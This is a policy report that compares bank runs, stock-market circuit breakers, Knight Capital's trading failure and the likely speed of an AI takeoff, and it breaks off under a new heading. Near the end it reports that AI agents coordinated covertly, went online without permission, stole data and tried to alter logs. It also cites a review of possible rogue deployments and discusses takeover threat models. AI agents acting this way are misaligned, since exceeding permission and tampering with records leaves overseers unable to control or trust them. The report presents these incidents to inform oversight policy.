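Depositors fled many banks besides SVB and Signature. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) looked for runs in the records of payments between banks. Large depositors who leave a bank normally wire their money to another one, and the record of each wire shows the time, sender, receiver and amount. The data cover nearly the whole banking system, so they include runs on banks that survived and never made the news.

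The study found 22 bank runs in March 2023. A few very large depositors drove them by moving their money to the biggest banks or out of the banking system. Banks with weaker finances were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks avoided one. Publicly traded banks suffered a disproportionate share of the runs. Cipriani and colleagues take this as evidence that depositors were partly reacting to one another, since they can all see a share price fall at the same time. This resembles the mechanism in the Diamond-Dybvig model, although weak finances also mattered.

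The surviving banks paid departing customers by borrowing from the home loan banks and the discount window rather than by selling their bonds, which would have turned hidden losses into real ones. They also raised the interest they paid on deposits. Over the following months they replaced the uninsured money they had lost with insured deposits, which cost them more.

This is the best evidence that working access to loans matters, but the survivors may have faced slower runs than SVB did, and from Sunday evening they also benefited from the guarantee and the new lending program. The study also comes from employees of Federal Reserve banks, which run the discount window. Still, the payment records show that most of the banks hit by a run survived it, which a study of failures alone would miss.

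### Whether rescue powers encourage risk

The main objection to these powers is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. Congress capped deposit insurance partly so that large depositors would watch their banks and leave the reckless ones. Depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to check, so their banks can take risks at lower cost. GAO reviewed 18 studies and interviewed four academics, and found general agreement that covering all deposits can have this effect. The 2023 decision may have strengthened the expectation of a rescue, because few people had thought banks of that size were too big to fail.

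Officials may also act too readily. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that officials had "itchy trigger fingers", since the failure of two mid-sized banks posed little danger in itself and other banks might have coped without help. Nobody can rule this out, because the agencies intervened before anyone could see what would have happened otherwise.

Congress had already tightened the powers once, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Officials had invoked the systemic risk exception five times in 2008 and 2009, each time for banks that the FDIC had not taken over. For example, they used it to guarantee part of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets and to back new debt for any bank that did not opt out. The act restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. It also requires the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to be open to a broad group of borrowers,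 protect taxpayers from losses, and exclude insolvent firms.

Under these limits, officials could protect SVB's depositors only after the bank had closed. Its shareholders and bondholders got no protection. The Treasury Secretary must also notify Congress within three days of using the exception, and GAO must review each use. Congress has since required the failed bank's regulator to report on its own supervision of the bank, which makes it more awkward for a regulator to leave a problem unaddressed and then rely on a rescue.

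Defenders of the exception reply that a financial crisis can cost far more than a guarantee. They can also point out that large depositors were not watching SVB closely. Its weaknesses were visible in public filings, as Kupiec told the Senate, yet on 1 March 2023 only one of 24 stock analysts recommended selling its shares. When depositors did react, they did so in a day, too quickly for managers to change course. The threat of losses does little to make a bank safer when depositors react so late and so suddenly, and it spreads panic to others.

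The reply is weaker on future bank runs. Customers have now seen the government cover every deposit at two mid-sized banks, and no official can credibly promise never to do it again. Regulators have tried to make another such rescue less necessary. In guidance from August 2024, they told certain large banks to plan for their own failure without assuming that the government will use the exception. The FDIC would prefer to raise the insurance limit for accounts that businesses use to pay workers and suppliers, which would protect wages while leaving other large deposits at risk. It is hard to define those accounts in a way that stops banks and wealthy customers from relabeling savings to qualify.

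## Automatic trading halts in market crashes

The officials who guaranteed SVB's deposits had a weekend to decide. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of that in the next two, too quickly for any regulator to call a meeting. The fall in the futures market ended when an exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds.

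### The crash of 6 May 2010

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Investors who want protection against a fall in the whole stock market often sell E-mini futures, which follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Other traders watch for gaps between futures prices and share prices. If futures fall first, they sell shares, so share prices soon fall too.

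The Eastern times below come from two early official accounts. The first is Schapiro's *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010), which she gave to Congress as head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets. A week later, the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published more detail in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The Dow is an index of 30 large companies.

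| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | The Dow is down 1.5% amid worries about Greek debt |
| 2:32 | One large investor starts selling E-mini futures |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.16% |
| About 90 seconds later | The Dow has regained 543 points of the 573 it lost after 2:42 |
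| 2:51 | The large investor finishes selling |
| 4:00 | The Dow closes down 3.2% |

The investor sold 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner. According to the two agencies' final report, in September 2010, the selling program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. That is a reasonable way to hide a large order in a busy market, but high volume does not always mean many willing buyers. In 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. They were mostly trading the same contracts with each other, and the extra volume made the selling program sell faster.

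The pause came from a rule called stop logic, which guards against chains of automatic selling. Before completing a trade, the exchange's software checks the waiting stop-loss orders, which sell once the price drops to a level the investor chose. If filling these orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, the software pauses trading for five seconds while new orders come in. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the E-mini reopened at about 1,056 and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

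The fall ended at the pause, after 13 minutes of selling, though buyers might have returned without it because prices had fallen so far. CME had designed the rule for thin overnight trading, and it had already been triggered several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares kept falling. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but others collapsed. Procter & Gamble fell 37%, and one share that had opened above $40 traded for a cent. Many firms that normally offer to buy had withdrawn, so market orders to sell, which accept the best price available, were filled at whatever bids remained. Some of these were stub quotes, bids of about a cent that dealers post to meet a duty to quote a price when they don't want to trade. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped such sales.

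The New York Stock Exchange did have its own safeguard, which switched a share whose price was moving fast to slower, manual trading. Other exchanges kept trading the same share at full speed. Critics said orders went to those exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers, while defenders said the slowdown attracted buyers to New York. The preliminary report did not resolve the disagreement.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the crash. The cancellations affected 286 securities. If someone had sold at 55% below the earlier price, the sale stood. Nobody could have known the cutoff during the crash, which gave bargain hunters a reason to stay away when sellers needed them.

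### Why the market-wide halt did not fire

American markets adopted circuit breakers in October 1988. A year earlier, the Dow had lost almost 23% in a day, and the next day several exchanges separately suspended trading, nearly shutting the markets down. A presidential task force concluded that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The first rules set the triggers in points, so each trigger represented a smaller percentage fall as the market rose. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, about 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of the restart, the Dow had fallen to the second trigger, at 550 points, and the market closed early. Regulators and exchanges agreed that a 7% fall had not justified closing the market. In 1998 they raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%, and ruled that a 10% fall would not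 stop trading at or after 2:30 pm.

In 2010 the Dow fell by just under 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because it was after 2:30 p.m. The rules had been changed after a false alarm, and only a fall of at least 20% could halt trading in the last 90 minutes of the day.

### Disputes over the cause

According to the final report, the large order started the crash and the high-frequency traders' reaction made it so severe. Chilton saw "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news and a shortage of buyers earlier that day. The preliminary report contains some evidence against blaming the order alone. The investor accounted for only about 9% of trading while selling and kept selling as prices recovered, and traders had made sales of similar size before.

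In 2015 American prosecutors blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty the next year. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, because he had switched off his program minutes before the steepest fall.

The stop logic worked before anyone had established what caused the crash. The preliminary report took 12 days, the final one almost five months, and the charges against Sarao nearly five years, so a halt that required a diagnosis would have come too late to help.

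### Price bands and market-wide halts

The SEC's first fix, approved on 10 June 2010, required exchanges to pause trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause applied to every venue at once to give buyers and sellers time, according to a statement quoted in HousingWire's *SEC approves circuit breakers*.

This pause came only after trades had already happened at bad prices, and a single mistaken trade could set it off. From 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands, which prevent such trades. The process runs as follows:

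1. Software calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, normally 5% either way for large companies and wider for many others.
3. No venue may trade the share outside the band.
4. If the best offers reach the edge of the band and stay there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses everywhere for five minutes.
5. The share's home exchange collects orders during the pause and reopens trading with an auction at a single price.

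The exchanges also rewrote the market-wide halts. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out the current rules, which compare the S&P 500 with its previous close:

| Fall | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the first two levels can halt trading only once a day, so trading does not stop and start repeatedly when the market hovers around a 7% fall. The halts also cover trading outside the exchanges, and CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists matching limits for futures. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its low on 6 May 2010, so these rules would have stopped trading that afternoon.

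### August 2015 and March 2020

The price bands had their first serious test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent American shares down sharply at the opening. Bourgaize Murray, in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that more than 1,200 shares and funds were paused. But SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, which means many were paused more than once.

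Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share, were affected most. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by trading one against the other. With parts of the basket paused or not yet open, they couldn't tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves while trading it, so some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Each pause made sense for the individual share, but hundreds together removed the information that traders needed to price everything else. The market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger a general halt.

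The general halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It took effect within six minutes of the opening on 9, 12 and 16 March, and in the early afternoon on 18 March. The S&P 500's fall never reached the 13% trigger, but the index closed down 12% on 16 March. It kept falling until 23 March, when the Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds without a fixed limit.

A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges were judging their own rules. Regulators had approved the 1988 rules to give traders time to take in information and to let buyers and sellers find a balance, not to hold prices up. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, questioned whether trading needed to stop so often during "a major fundamental shock". Prices in March 2020 were falling largely because the economy was closing, and a 15-minute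 break could not change that. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) argues that halts delay the adjustment of prices to real news and concludes that they should be a last resort.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both triggers fired on the first day. On 7 January the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. The fall reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

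The two triggers were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had to do it at once. In the American system the gap is six points, and the second trigger only pauses trading for another 15 minutes. Chinese shares were also so volatile that a 5% fall was fairly ordinary. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and concluded that the breakers had failed.

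### The magnet effect

This rush to sell before a halt works much like a bank run. Economists call it the magnet effect because prices seem to be drawn towards the trigger.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) use a model of investors who know the halt rule to explain how an approaching halt can push prices down. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $100 and buys $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can keep her debt under control by selling gradually as prices fall. During a halt she can't sell, and if the shares reopen at half their price, she has lost everything. She therefore has to reduce her borrowing before the halt. Optimists are the investors who borrow to buy, so as they sell, more pessimistic investors have more influence on prices. Prices then fall further, which brings the market closer to a halt and makes the remaining borrowers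 sell.

In the model, volatility rises steeply as the market nears the trigger. As a simple illustration, suppose prices move randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5% over ten minutes, and the market is 1% above the trigger. The chance of hitting the trigger in those ten minutes is about 5%. If nervous selling doubles the volatility, the chance rises to about 32%.

Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model. In their account, a halt does harm when it stops people from trading to share risk, but can do good when it stops irrational speculation. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, likewise treat halts as a remedy for panics in securities markets, but find economic conditions in which exchanges should not use them.

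Other evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but don't always stop trading. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus among earlier studies. One of them, covering 345 shares in Taiwan, found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit but showed only weak signs of doing so towards the lower one. Another, covering American bond futures, found that prices tended to turn back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports in its title a cooling-off effect, the opposite of a magnet effect. But *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that one measure of the pull of individual shares' upper limits grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide trigger, though the study used only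 a small group of shares.

The pull probably depends on how much traders stand to lose by being caught in a halt. Few people would sell in a panic to avoid a five-second pause, and hardly anyone could react in time.

### Knight Capital's missing off switch

Exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, which may happen long after one firm's software has gone wrong. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it had no reliable way to stop its system. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

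In late July a technician installed new code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed one of the eight. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that program on. The old program broke each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much had been filled, without retesting the rest of the program.

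From 8:01 am on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and an error in the old program. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not normally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes it made four million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with unintended positions worth more than $6 billion.

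Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the opening. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started the old program on those as well.

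Knight lost roughly $10 million for each minute it spent searching. Disconnecting the router would have lost Knight some business and annoyed its customers. Since 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to have automatic limits on the orders they send, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some of one trading group's strategies.

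The market's safeguards were a poor substitute for checks by Knight itself. Knight's trading helped move 37 of the 154 stocks by more than 10%, but prices in many of the others showed little sign of a problem. Knight's records would have revealed the error much sooner, because its router was sending out far more orders than it received.

### When an automatic halt works

An automatic halt needs a quantity that computers can measure continuously. Prices suit this well because they are public and change many times a second. A case count that arrives ten days late would be too slow, and it is not obvious what measure would work for AI. Even prices can be misleading. On 24 August 2015, the S&P 500 at first understated the market's fall because the index used old prices for shares that had not yet started trading that day.

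The stop also has to be easy to reverse and do little harm. An automatic system that can't identify the cause of a fall can be trusted to act only if a false alarm does almost no damage. Closing a national stock market for a day does much more, and the prospect of a closure gives people a reason to sell beforehand. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a full halt and a price limit, and found that they prevented falls about equally well. But under the limit, unfilled sell orders piled up and blocked the recovery. The halt had an advantage only for mistaken orders in single shares.

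All trading venues have to halt at the same time, or trading moves to the ones still open. American regulators could require this because they had authority over all the exchanges. If some of the exchanges had been in a country that refused to take part, a halt would have shifted trading to those exchanges.

Finally, a halt needs a rule for restarting trading. China's market reopened after 15 minutes, whether or not buyers had returned, and collapsed again. After August 2015, American exchanges changed how individual shares reopen. If the reopening auction would produce a price too far from the last one, or leave too many orders unmatched, the home exchange now extends the pause by five minutes, widens the range of acceptable prices and tries again, while the other venues wait.

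## How fast an AI takeoff could move and how it differs from earlier crises

An AI takeoff would almost certainly be slower than a flash crash, which takes minutes. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do all the work of AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their estimate comes from a simple model with one very uncertain number. Several obstacles could also prevent a takeoff altogether.

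### A model of self-accelerating research

AI systems could speed up AI research through better chips or better software. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, because a company can put an improved system to work almost immediately, while new chips need years of manufacturing and construction. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much work a given stock of chips can do with it, and let L be the amount of research labour. In the model,

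growth rate of S = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ captures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β captures how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

When AI systems do all the research, L no longer depends on how many people a company can hire. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so what matters is whether λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, r = λ/β. Progress fades if r is below 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. With β at about 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, successive doublings of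 S take this many months:

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 10 | 24 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The 4.5-month figure is a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of AI training. The bottom row is close to the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI, which Chan and colleagues rely on. The central values of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. AI systems would then make what is now a year's progress in about five weeks.

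The 90% intervals around those three estimates run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Companies were also adding chips rapidly during the period studied, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. The average λ looks suspiciously high for this reason. It implies that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume at most twice as fast. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. Other flaws bias the estimates toward slower progress. The estimates mostly leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, although many mediocre researchers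 may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in, each day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day, so the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

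### Why the curve would bend

Taken literally, the bottom row of the table implies that infinitely many doublings would follow the ninth in less than two months. Nobody expects this to happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains what would prevent it. Ord points out that the feedback loop works in rounds, because a company has to build a system, test it and put it to work before the system can help with its successor. He calls the length of a round the generation time, the term epidemiologists use for the interval between one infection and the next.

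If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how much each round adds. It can still grow faster than exponentially for a while. Ord thinks growth in a takeoff might start out exponential at the pace of human researchers, then speed up as AI systems take over more of the work and shorten the rounds. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as improvements run out.

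He also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because later rounds may add more or less than earlier ones. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look explosive but would not imply an explosion. An official who waits for proof of an intelligence explosion will therefore wait too long. Whether one is under way may not matter much for public safety, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

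### What could hold a takeoff back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating the researchers does not supply more chips. How much this matters depends on the size of the experiments. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. If researchers can reliably predict large-scale results from small experiments, as they already can in some cases, chips matter less. But some ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when a company trains with a lot of computing power. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important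 resource" for AI research.

Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, companies get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research offers the same kind of quick feedback, but fields like biology often don't.

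Work that resists automation would limit the speed-up even if AI did everything else instantly. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research could go at most ten times faster. Judgement may be one kind of work that resists automation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

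Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the bottom row of the table, the ninth doubling takes two weeks, so a company would have to double its software quality several times during a single training run. It could do this only by improving existing models with further training or better tools, or by making training much faster. It is unclear how far either method can go.

A takeoff inside a laboratory would still need time to affect the outside world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that make discoveries by choosing and testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. With physical experiments 100 times slower than digital ones, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with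 9.4 in the digital setting. This result depends heavily on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test, and a clever scientist might design a quicker test or run many at once. But drug trials and chip factories do take time, and Luuk accepts that purely digital domains are an exception. AI research and computer hacking are mostly digital, so the argument is less reassuring about them than about new weapons or medicines.

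### The pace in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

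The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for imprecise estimates of how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress on several measures has clearly accelerated since the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

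For a takeoff, it matters how much of this acceleration comes from AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look by outsiders so far. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. At double the pace, two years of progress would take one year, which is far short of a rapid takeoff.

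Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this evidence strongly suggests AI systems will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raises his estimate of the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. Research sped up although the supply of chips did not grow any faster, which refutes the view that a shortage of chips would cancel out any gain in labour. But chips could still become the bottleneck later. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't keep accelerating, and thinks society can't handle that either.

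One of Anthropic's own measures has risen faster still. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share of the company's research led by AI at 26% in August, after doubling roughly once a month since March. The share can't double twice more, because that would take it past 100%. A share like this can show that automation is nearly complete, but it is little help in predicting the pace of progress afterwards.

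### How much time that leaves

To use these doubling times in the window formula, we also need a critical level, which nobody knows for AI. As an illustration, we can use a time horizon of 500 working hours, or about three months, which would cover many AI research projects. Reaching that level from 27 hours takes 4.2 doublings. If outsiders learn what a model can do three months after the company does, a government needs five months to pass a law, as Britain did after the run on Northern Rock, and companies need three months to comply, the delays add up to 11 months.

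| Doubling time of the time horizon | Months to 500 hours | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, as in 2019–2025 | 29 | +18 |
| 3.6 months, as now | 15 | +4 |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling taking 76% as long as the last | 10 | −1 |
| 1.8 months | 8 | −3 |

A law passed in five months would have been well in time at the old pace, but at the present pace it would be only just in time, and any acceleration would make it late. The error of 2.3 times that ErnestScribbler considers would by itself add or remove more than four months, so the law in the second row could turn out to be either early or late.

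The growth rate also affects which delays are worth shortening. COVID-19 cases could grow tenfold in the ten days a laboratory took to report. An AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 7% in the same period. At AI's current pace, ministers have time to meet and argue but may not have time to legislate, so granting powers in advance is worth more than speeding up meetings. If the doubling time ever fell to two weeks, delays of a few days would matter too.

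### Krakovna's comparison with the coronavirus response

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew on the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that without better institutions, a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. Many people thought a takeoff over years would be safer because society could learn from experience, react to warning signs and come to agree that the problem was serious. Krakovna argued that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and largely wasted them. They had seen SARS and had weeks of warning from China, yet in March people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu.

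The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which would be quick enough if a takeoff lasted years. He also expected AI developers to learn from failures of weaker systems and prevent dangerous ones from being built, whereas nobody can prevent every pandemic. He initially argued that COVID-19 had posed many new problems, while the causes of AI failures would stay much the same as systems improved. Others answered that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, such as stocking protective equipment, and he conceded that novelty did not explain those failures.

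Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one because the virus appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would do a great deal of visible work long before it became dangerous, and people would notice it as they notice cars. Krakovna answered that people could notice today's systems without expecting much stronger ones. Someone with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that the warnings were overblown.

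The pace measured in 2026 gives Shah's argument about timing some support for now, since the time horizon gets little more than halfway through a doubling in two months. But late in the explosion that Chan and colleagues model, software quality would double about four times in two months. Shah himself noted that AI might never produce the kind of obvious crisis that pushed governments to act in March 2020. Krakovna's point about experience also needs a qualification. Taiwan and South Korea did learn from SARS and MERS, but they had suffered those outbreaks themselves. Countries that had only watched learned much less, and nobody has yet lived through an AI takeoff.

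### Where the comparison with earlier crises breaks down

Thailand could detect the coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan without relying on officials there. If a company uses an AI system only on its own premises, outsiders can test it independently only if the company or the law gives them access. Even when METR worked inside Anthropic by agreement, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. A company's own evidence may not be good enough either. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

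Even with full access, observers would have no agreed quantity to watch, as they do with deaths or withdrawals. AI researchers measure capability, which is not the same as harm, and whether it grows exponentially can depend on the scale they choose. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen steadily while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not capture anything the model learns in the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Without a unit of harm, nobody can say how much damage a month's delay would do, so the rule for acting under uncertainty can't give a precise answer. Taiwan's graded command centre is a better model because its first step did not depend on a precise estimate.

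Competition would also matter more in an AI takeoff than it did in the pandemic. A country that delayed its lockdown in 2020 gained a few weeks of normal trade and then usually had a worse epidemic, but an AI company that keeps going while others slow down may gain a lasting lead. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use such a lead to turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it. If companies elsewhere continued, one country's restrictions on AI would also protect it much less than good preparation and border controls could protect Taiwan from Covid. The nearest precedent is a stock market trading halt, which works only if every exchange observes it.

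Unlike a virus, an AI system might read the government's plans and respond to them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, stole private information from Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR carried out a wider review of systems in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Traders who sell before an expected halt also respond to the rules meant to stop them, but they don't tamper with the exchange's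 records. An off switch of the kind Knight Capital lacked would have to be out of the AI system's reach, as would the records that trigger it.

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the flash crash, and depositors got their money back after the bank runs. Epidemics kill people, but they end, and governments that failed in spring 2020 could try to do better in autumn. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could lead to harm that leaves no chance to try again, such as AI systems that spread beyond their operators' computers and act against human interests, a small group that takes power permanently, or, at the extreme, human extinction. Such stakes justify acting on a lower probability of harm, but they don't justify every action. Emergency powers can also be hard to take back, and a government could use them to slow every company except a favoured one. After the swine flu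 programme of 1976, Neustadt and Fineberg recommended preparing in stages and reviewing each one. That still makes sense for measures that officials can undo, but it fails if they put off the decisive step until the harm is visible.

Unlike a virus, AI could also help the people responding to it. Security teams can use AI to find and repair weaknesses as fast as attackers exploit them. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments use AI to support their decisions, and that it could speed up research on AI safety. The benefit will be uneven. AI may speed up vaccine design as much as virus design, but people still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient, while the virus spreads by itself. No one yet knows how to make AI systems supervise other AI systems reliably. An agency that hopes to rely on AI in an emergency would have to choose its tools, check their advice and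 train its staff beforehand.

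## How governments and companies responded to AI capability jumps in 2026

The United States had no public procedure for restricting an AI model when Anthropic announced, on 7 April 2026, that it had built one too dangerous for general release. Over the next four months, American officials warned the largest banks, drew up a voluntary testing scheme, and forced a later Anthropic model offline within about a day of hearing about a flaw. That summer, OpenAI received a warning about its agents and let them continue. Letters, news reports and company statements give dates for most of these steps, so we can see which parts of the response worked and which caused delays.

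### The Mythos warning

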